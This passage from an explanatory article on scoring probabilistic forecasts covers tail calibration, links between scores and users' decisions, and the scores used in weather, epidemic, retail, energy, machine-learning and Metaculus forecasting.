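Even unlimited data doesn't fully solve the tail problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper score, as long as the expected scores involved are finite, a forecast can have a completely different kind of tail from the truth and still have an arbitrarily small excess score.

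The proof is short. Let G be the true distribution, let F have a heavier tail, and form the mixture M = (1 − λ)G + λF with a small share λ. If outcomes came from M, forecasting M would be at least as good as forecasting G:

(1 − λ) S(M, G) + λ S(M, F) ≤ (1 − λ) S(G, G) + λ S(G, F).

Propriety also gives S(M, F) ≥ S(F, F). Rearranging,

d(M, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × d(G, F).

The excess score of M therefore vanishes as λ shrinks. But far enough out, the heavier tail dominates M however small λ is.

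In the original temperature example, suppose a forecaster mixes 0.1% of the t forecast into the correct normal forecast. Her excess NLL is at most 0.001, and her excess CRPS is one millionth of the pure t forecast's. But the probability she gives to a temperature above 40 °C is about 10¹⁶ times the true probability.

The NLL penalises a tail event heavily, but only if the event appears in the data. On a day of 40 °C, the normal forecast would score 51.6 and the mixture 18.1. But even if the mixture were the true distribution, a temperature above 40 °C would occur only about once in 38,000 years. A good average NLL on data without such events is therefore very little evidence that the forecast has the tail right.

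The NLL does rule out one kind of wrong tail, because it gives an infinite penalty when an outcome falls where the forecast has zero density, however far out the forecast cuts off. The CRPS and the interval score barely penalize a distant cut-off.

Weighted scores have the same limitation, and Allen and colleagues prove that using a whole class of scores together doesn't remove it. Landsgesell and colleagues mention it as a limitation of their work on foundation models. Less extreme features, such as a 99% quantile, can still be scored. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that these are often what users need.

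### Checking and training the tails

Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration directly above a high threshold t. The first check is on occurrence: outcomes should exceed t as often as the forecasts say on average. The second is on severity. Among the outcomes above t, the values

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Severity alone would bring back the extremist's trick, because a forecaster can describe the sizes of heatwaves correctly while predicting one every day. The occurrence check catches her.

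Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, applied these checks to three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They trained the same neural network on the CRPS 100 times with different random starts. The 100 versions had flat PIT histograms and nearly the same CRPS, but above 12.5 metres per second some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated.

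They then trained on the CRPS plus either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. The table shows the average changes on new data, compared with training on the CRPS alone.

| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Linear model | Tail penalty | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.8% worse |
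| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | 49% better | 10% better | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% better | 16% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | 49% better | 1% better | 0.2% worse |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% better | 42% worse | 1.0% worse |

The 187% is relative to a small starting error, since the linear model was already well calibrated overall, and in absolute terms the model gained more in the tail than it lost overall. The weighted CRPS seems the better first choice, because it improved all three models' tails with little harm otherwise. Penalising overall miscalibration instead improved the neural network's overall calibration by 41% but made its tail calibration 59% worse. The threshold was only about the 97.5th percentile of wind speeds, so none of these results show how the models would do in a once-in-a-century storm.

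### From scores to decisions

How much the tails matter depends on how people use the forecast. Suppose a fruit grower can protect her trees from frost at a cost c, and an unprotected frost costs her 1. She should protect them when the forecast probability of frost, p, exceeds c. Compared with perfect hindsight, she loses 1 − c if she doesn't protect them and frost comes, and c if she protects them and there is no frost.

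These losses can be added up over many growers whose costs c are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If frost comes, the growers with c above p were unprotected, and their losses total (1 − p)²/2. If it doesn't, the total is p²/2. Both totals are half the Brier score. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all temperature thresholds, so it is proportional to the total loss of users spread evenly over all thresholds and cost ratios.

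Other scores correspond to other populations. Weighting the growers by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the logarithmic score for frost, which puts much more weight on growers for whom protection is very cheap or very expensive compared with the damage. The threshold-weighted CRPS leaves out people who don't care about the chosen region. Conversely, Lerch and colleagues note that any utility function leads to a proper score, namely the loss from the decision that looks best under the forecast.

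If the costs of forecast errors are known, they can determine which score to use. Suppose a shop loses *a* for each sale it misses and *b* for each item left unsold. Its loss from stocking *q* items when demand is *y* is (*a* + *b*) times the pinball loss at level *a*/(*a* + *b*). A shop that loses nine times as much on a missed sale as on an unsold item should compare models by their pinball loss at the 90% quantile.

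The shop's costs can settle the earlier disagreement over which is better, a forecast that was too wide by a factor of 1.41 or one that was too narrow by the same factor. If demand is normally distributed, the narrow forecast is better for the shop when a missed sale costs less than about 23 times as much as an unsold item. Above that ratio, the wide one is better.

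## Which scores do forecasters and machine learning researchers use, and why?

A shop that knows its costs can derive a score from them, but a weather service or a public benchmark usually can't, because its forecasts serve many users with different costs. In that case, the choice of score often depends on the form of the forecasts. The CRPS suits samples, the pinball loss and the scores built from it suit quantiles, and the NLL needs a density.

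### Weather: the CRPS

Weather centres run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions, and the CRPS can score the resulting ensemble directly. Waghmare and Ziegel call the CRPS the most popular score in meteorology for numerical quantities. They credit this partly to its practical advantages, including its ease of use with ensembles, and partly to "historical reasons".

ECMWF, the European weather centre, publishes a yearly review of its forecasts. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition, tracks the ensemble with a CRPS skill score whose baseline is the long-run climate distribution. For rainfall, it reports the number of days ahead at which skill drops below 10%, which is about a week.

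Some years are easier to forecast than others, so they also compare the ensemble with ERA5, an older system that stays fixed. ERA5 gives a single forecast, which they turn into a normal distribution using its errors over the previous 30 days. They call this a challenging benchmark because it is a continuous distribution, while the ensemble has only 50 members. Under the plug-in estimate of the CRPS, 50 draws from the true distribution score 2% worse on average than the distribution itself.

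ECMWF's upgrade in November 2024 improved the CRPS of winter temperature forecasts in the northern hemisphere by 11% one day ahead and 2% ten days ahead. For wind speed, the gains were 12% and 6%, partly because the ensemble spread increased. ECMWF later noticed that some members had become rather extreme, and it will probably reduce the spread again. The CRPS detects this fault poorly. If 49 members match the observed wind speed exactly and one is 20 metres per second too high, the CRPS is only 0.008 metres per second.

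One of ECMWF's headline measures is the share of temperature forecasts with a CRPS above 5 °C, which fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. The measure is easy to explain, but it isn't proper. In the temperature example, where the true standard deviation is 2 °C, an honest forecaster's CRPS exceeds 5 °C about once in 460 days. Claiming a standard deviation of 4 °C reduces this to once in 2,800 days, because a wider forecast has a lower CRPS when the outcome is far from the forecast mean. Overstating the spread in this way would worsen the average CRPS, so the two measures should appear together.

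In July 2025, ECMWF put a machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF used CRPS to compare the two ensembles' temperature forecasts from August 2025 to February 2026. CRPS is the natural choice for comparing two ensembles, but it may slightly favour AIFS ENS, which, as ECMWF explains, was trained on it.

### Epidemics: from the log score to the weighted interval score

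FluSight, the influenza forecasting contest of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has used both kinds of score. In its early seasons, teams forecast the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, and gave a probability for each of a set of bins. The contest rules in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, an undated page from that period, made the log score the only measure of accuracy. (The truncated and multi-bin versions described earlier were improper variants of it.)

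*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten seasons and has to use two scores. For 2014/15 to 2019/20, it uses the exponentiated log score. Exponentiating a team's average log score gives the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the observed bins, so a team that gave 40% one week and 10% the next gets 20%. This doesn't change the ranking, and the result is easier to read than an average logarithm. For 2021/22 to 2024/25, when teams forecast hospital admissions, the paper uses the weighted interval score (WIS) relative to a baseline, on a log scale.

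The Covid-19 pandemic came between those two periods. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for quantiles rather than bins. Bracher and colleagues explain that one set of bins would have had to suit every place and week, although Covid-19 numbers varied enormously between states and over time, and that teams were working under time pressure. The same quantile format works for a forecast of three deaths or three thousand. Since quantiles don't determine a log score, the Hub needed a different score, the WIS.

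Bracher and colleagues also give statistical reasons for using the WIS. They expected forecasts of Covid-19 deaths to miss badly more often than forecasts of seasonal flu, which has a long record to learn from. Among forecasts that miss, closer ones get a better WIS, and the score needs no arbitrary cap on large penalties. They add that the choice of score should depend on the consequences of different errors, and that the preferences of health officials and the public still needed study. The argument for using the WIS in epidemics is therefore practical and statistical, and isn't based on measured consequences of errors.

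FluSight now uses the same format. In 2024–25, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, it asked for 23 quantiles for each of 53 regions at three horizons, or 3,657 numbers per team per week. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored forecasts mainly by their WIS relative to a baseline that carries the current number of admissions forward. A value below 1 means that a model beat the baseline. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only 6 of 23 models did so in the first season of hospital admission forecasts, and 12 of 18 did in the next.

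Forecasters also use the WIS to build forecasts. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* describes ensembles that use the WIS of each FluSight team's earlier forecasts to combine the teams' submissions.

Weekly quantiles don't show how the weeks are related. Suppose each of the next three weeks has a 10% chance of exceeding a hospital's capacity. The chance that at least one of them does could be anywhere from 10%, if all three would exceed it together, to 30%, if no two would. Bracher and colleagues note that separate weekly forecasts often reflect peak demand poorly. Forecasters in the earlier FluSight contests predicted the timing and height of the peak directly, but such targets are harder to define for a new disease than for a seasonal one.

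Forecasters still use the log score where binning is practical. *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, a 2025 study of Hong Kong, reports a binned log score alongside the weighted interval score (WIS).

### Sales: scaled scores in the M competitions

The M competitions, organised by the forecaster Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, compare methods on large collections of series. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. Teams could submit a 95% interval with each point forecast, so the interval score was the obvious choice. To make scores comparable across series, the organisers divided each series' score by its average absolute change from the same season a year earlier in the training data.

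Suppose a team's 95% interval for monthly sales runs from 80 to 120 units, and actual sales are 126. The interval score is the width, 40, plus a penalty of 40 for each of the six units above the interval, which makes 280. If sales in the training data typically changed by 10 units from one year to the next, the scaled score is 280 divided by 10, or 28.

The nine quantiles in M5 were the median and the ends of the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. The inner quantiles describe ordinary demand, and the outer ones matter for deciding how much extra stock to hold. For each series, the organisers averaged the pinball losses and divided the result by the series' average absolute change from one day to the next. They then weighted each series by its revenue.

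This scale factor can give much more weight to products that rarely sell. Corani and colleagues report an average of about six days between sales in the M5's individual product series. If a product sells one unit every six days, its daily sales rise by one and fall by one in each cycle, an average change of one third of a unit a day. Dividing by one third triples its loss. If a product's sales change by five units a day, its loss is divided by five, so the same pinball loss counts 15 times as much for the slow seller. The revenue weights offset some of this, since slow sellers usually bring in less money.

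### Energy: pinball loss and CRPS

Entrants in the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition forecast the 1st to 99th percentiles and were scored on their average pinball loss. Bracher and colleagues point out that this average is exactly half the WIS for the same quantiles. An epidemiologist and an energy forecaster may therefore be using the same score under different names and on different scales.

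Pinball losses suit electricity markets because a shortage and a surplus seldom cost the same. Suppose a wind farm operator must promise tomorrow's output in advance. Each megawatt-hour the operator fails to deliver costs €15, and each one produced beyond the promise earns €5 less than if it had been sold in advance. The operator should promise the 25% quantile, because 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25. Operators facing different prices need different quantiles, so there is reason to score all these quantiles in a competition with many potential users.

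Averaging over all levels leads to the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel say that energy researchers widely use it to evaluate forecasts of power, load and prices, and increasingly to train models. They link the demand for such forecasts to the growth of wind and solar power, whose output depends on the weather.

Neither score covers decisions that depend on several hours at once, such as when to charge a battery. The usual extension of the CRPS to several quantities, the energy score, replaces distances between numbers with distances between vectors. The energy score is relatively insensitive to errors in the correlations between quantities, so Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015. It compares the forecast and observed differences between pairs of quantities.

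### Machine learning: from the NLL to a mixture of scores

For years, researchers tested probabilistic regression on about ten small datasets from the public UCI repository at the University of California, Irvine. José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams used them in 2015 to evaluate Bayesian neural networks, and reported the test log-likelihood and the root mean squared error. Later work on dropout and neural network ensembles followed the same setup, which made results comparable across papers.

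The NLL suited these models because most of them output a normal distribution or a mixture of normals and were trained by maximum likelihood. Waghmare and Ziegel argue that maximum likelihood has long been successful largely because it gives simple formulas for many standard distributions and is asymptotically optimal under fairly mild conditions.

The datasets were less suitable for the NLL. The yacht dataset has 308 cases, so a 10% test set has about 31. A normal forecast that misses one of them by five standard deviations adds 0.4 to the average NLL. Researchers repeated the test on 20 random splits, but these reuse the same 308 cases, so the same unusual case can appear in several test sets.

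Newer benchmarks are larger and use several scores. ScoringBench reports the CRPS, interval scores and density-based scores, and Izbicki and Rodrigues use both the NLL and the CRPS. Benchmarks use several scores partly because some models output histograms or quantiles, which suit the NLL poorly.

Researchers who work on prediction intervals, including those who use conformal methods, usually have only two endpoints to score, so they can't compute the NLL or the CRPS. Instead they report coverage and width, and often the Winkler score.

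Time-series foundation models, which forecast new series without further training, have their own benchmarks. GIFT-Eval, from Salesforce, and fev-bench, from Amazon, both average pinball losses over the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. GIFT-Eval reports the result as CRPS, while fev-bench reports it as a scaled quantile loss. Several foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos-Bolt, output exactly these nine quantiles.

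The benchmarks then have to combine results from very different datasets. GIFT-Eval divides each model's score by that of a simple seasonal forecast and takes the geometric mean of these ratios. fev-bench reports a similar skill score and a win rate. Win rates and averaged ratios can mislead when test sets are short. For win rates, fev-bench reduces this risk by counting wins per task instead of per series, since a task usually pools many series.

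### How does a CRPS from nine quantiles differ from the full score?

A benchmark with nine quantiles averages the pinball loss over nine levels instead of all possible levels, and the result depends more on where those levels lie than on how many there are. The table shows this for the temperature forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. Each score is twice the average pinball loss, and the last column gives its expected value when the forecast is correct.

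| Quantile levels | Outcome 20 °C | Outcome 23 °C | Outcome 30 °C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels (CRPS) | 0.47 °C | 1.99 °C | 8.87 °C | 1.13 °C |
| 9 levels: 10%, 20%, …, 90% | 0.49 °C | 2.20 °C | 9.20 °C | 1.23 °C |
| 7 levels: 5%, 20%, 35%, …, 95% | 0.44 °C | 1.88 °C | 8.80 °C | 1.09 °C |
| 23 levels of the Covid-19 and flu hubs | 0.43 °C | 1.75 °C | 8.50 °C | 1.01 °C |
| 9 levels of the M5 | 0.35 °C | 1.28 °C | 7.60 °C | 0.75 °C |

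The seven evenly spaced levels come from an example by Bracher and colleagues that uses a median and three intervals. Their expected score is within 4% of the CRPS. The hubs' score is lower than the CRPS because they use extra levels in the tails. The M5's score is lower still because four of its nine levels lie in the outer 5% of the distribution.

Nine quantiles could approximate the CRPS much more closely if their levels were 1/18, 3/18 and so on up to 17/18, the midpoints of nine equal intervals of probability. The expected score would then be within 1% of the CRPS.

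The choice of quantile levels also changes how heavily the score penalises wide forecasts relative to narrow ones, so it can affect rankings, which a constant percentage error would not. For the two forecasts that were too wide and too narrow by a factor of 1.41, the wide forecast's excess under the full CRPS is 1.41 times the narrow one's. This ratio rises to 1.56 with the levels from 10% to 90% and falls to 1.12 with the M5 levels. The outer quantiles penalise narrow forecasts most, so leaving them out strengthens the preference for narrow forecasts.

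Scoring only the nine levels from 10% to 90% also misses differences between forecasts beyond the outermost quantiles. Two models may give the same nine quantiles, with a 10% chance of more than 22.56 °C, but above that point one may put the temperature near 23 °C and the other near 40 °C. They get the same score whatever temperature is observed. The average is still a proper score for the nine quantiles, but it isn't comparable with a CRPS computed from a closed formula or from samples, even when both are labelled "CRPS".

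### Forecasting platforms: the log score on Metaculus

On Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, a numerical question might ask for a price or a date. Participants submit a density over a range that the question sets. The rules in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* base all scores on the log score, with higher values being better. (Good Judgment Open, a similar site, uses the Brier score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.)

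The difference between two forecasters' log scores doesn't depend on the units, so Metaculus can add up results for temperatures, dollars and dates without rescaling them for different units. Its Peer score subtracts the average of everyone else's log scores from the forecaster's own and multiplies the result by 100. The Baseline score instead compares the forecaster with a uniform density over the question's range.

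Suppose a question about tomorrow's temperature has a range from 0 to 40 °C. At 23 °C, the normal temperature forecast has 2.6 times the density of the uniform distribution. If the outcome must lie within the range, the Baseline score is 50 times the natural logarithm of this ratio, or +48.

Metaculus limits the log score's penalties by adding 1% of a uniform distribution to every forecast density. At 30 °C, this raises the normal forecast's density from almost zero to one hundredth of the uniform density, for a Baseline score of −230, the worst possible. The t forecast from earlier sections gets −183. The addition shrinks the gap between the two forecasts' log scores from 6.3 to 0.95, so the site's score is much less sensitive to the far tails than the ordinary NLL. As with any such addition by the organiser, forecasters could gain by subtracting it before they submit, but by no more than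 about 0.01 in log score.

The density also has an upper limit of about 35 times the uniform density. In the temperature question, a normal forecast reaches this limit at a standard deviation of 0.46 °C. The limit stops forecasters from earning enormous scores by putting a spike on a round number, but it also penalises a forecaster who knows the answer to a tenth of a degree.

Metaculus scores an outcome outside the range like a yes-or-no question, because participants submit only a total probability for each side, not a density. If the range ended at 25 °C and the normal forecast gave 0.6% to anything higher, its log score would be the logarithm of 0.006 whether the temperature reached 26 or 36 °C. The score stays proper because "above the range" is one more possible outcome. But forecasters get no credit for knowing how far above the range the outcome will fall, so a question whose range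 is too narrow wastes information.

Prizes can weaken the incentive to forecast honestly even when the score is proper. In tournaments, Metaculus adds up each person's Peer scores, and those with a positive total share the prize money in proportion to the square of their total. Squaring favours gambles because someone with an even chance of a total of 0 or 20 has an expected square of 200, while someone certain to get 10 has a square of 100. Metaculus describes the method as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then has less influence on the total.

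### Scores by field

| Field | Form of forecast | Usual score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Ensemble of samples | CRPS | Works without a density and has the units of the outcome; custom also plays a part |
| Epidemics | 23 quantiles | WIS, often relative to a baseline | Quantiles fit any range of counts but don't determine a log score |
| M4 competition | One 95% interval | Scaled interval score | Two endpoints per forecast, and series of very different sizes |
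| M5 competition | Nine quantiles | Weighted, scaled pinball loss | Stock decisions depend on particular quantiles |
| Energy | Quantiles or a full distribution | Pinball loss, CRPS | Shortage and surplus have different costs |
| Small UCI regression datasets | Density | NLL | Most models trained by maximum likelihood, and later papers kept the setup |
| Newer tabular benchmarks | Densities, histograms and quantiles | CRPS, interval scores and density-based scores | Models differ in what they output |
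| Time-series foundation models | Quantiles from 10% to 90% | Average pinball loss, sometimes labelled CRPS | Many models output these quantiles |
| Conformal and other interval methods | One interval | Winkler score with coverage and width | Only the endpoints are available |
| Metaculus | Density within a fixed range | Log score with limits on the density | Differences between forecasters don't depend on units |
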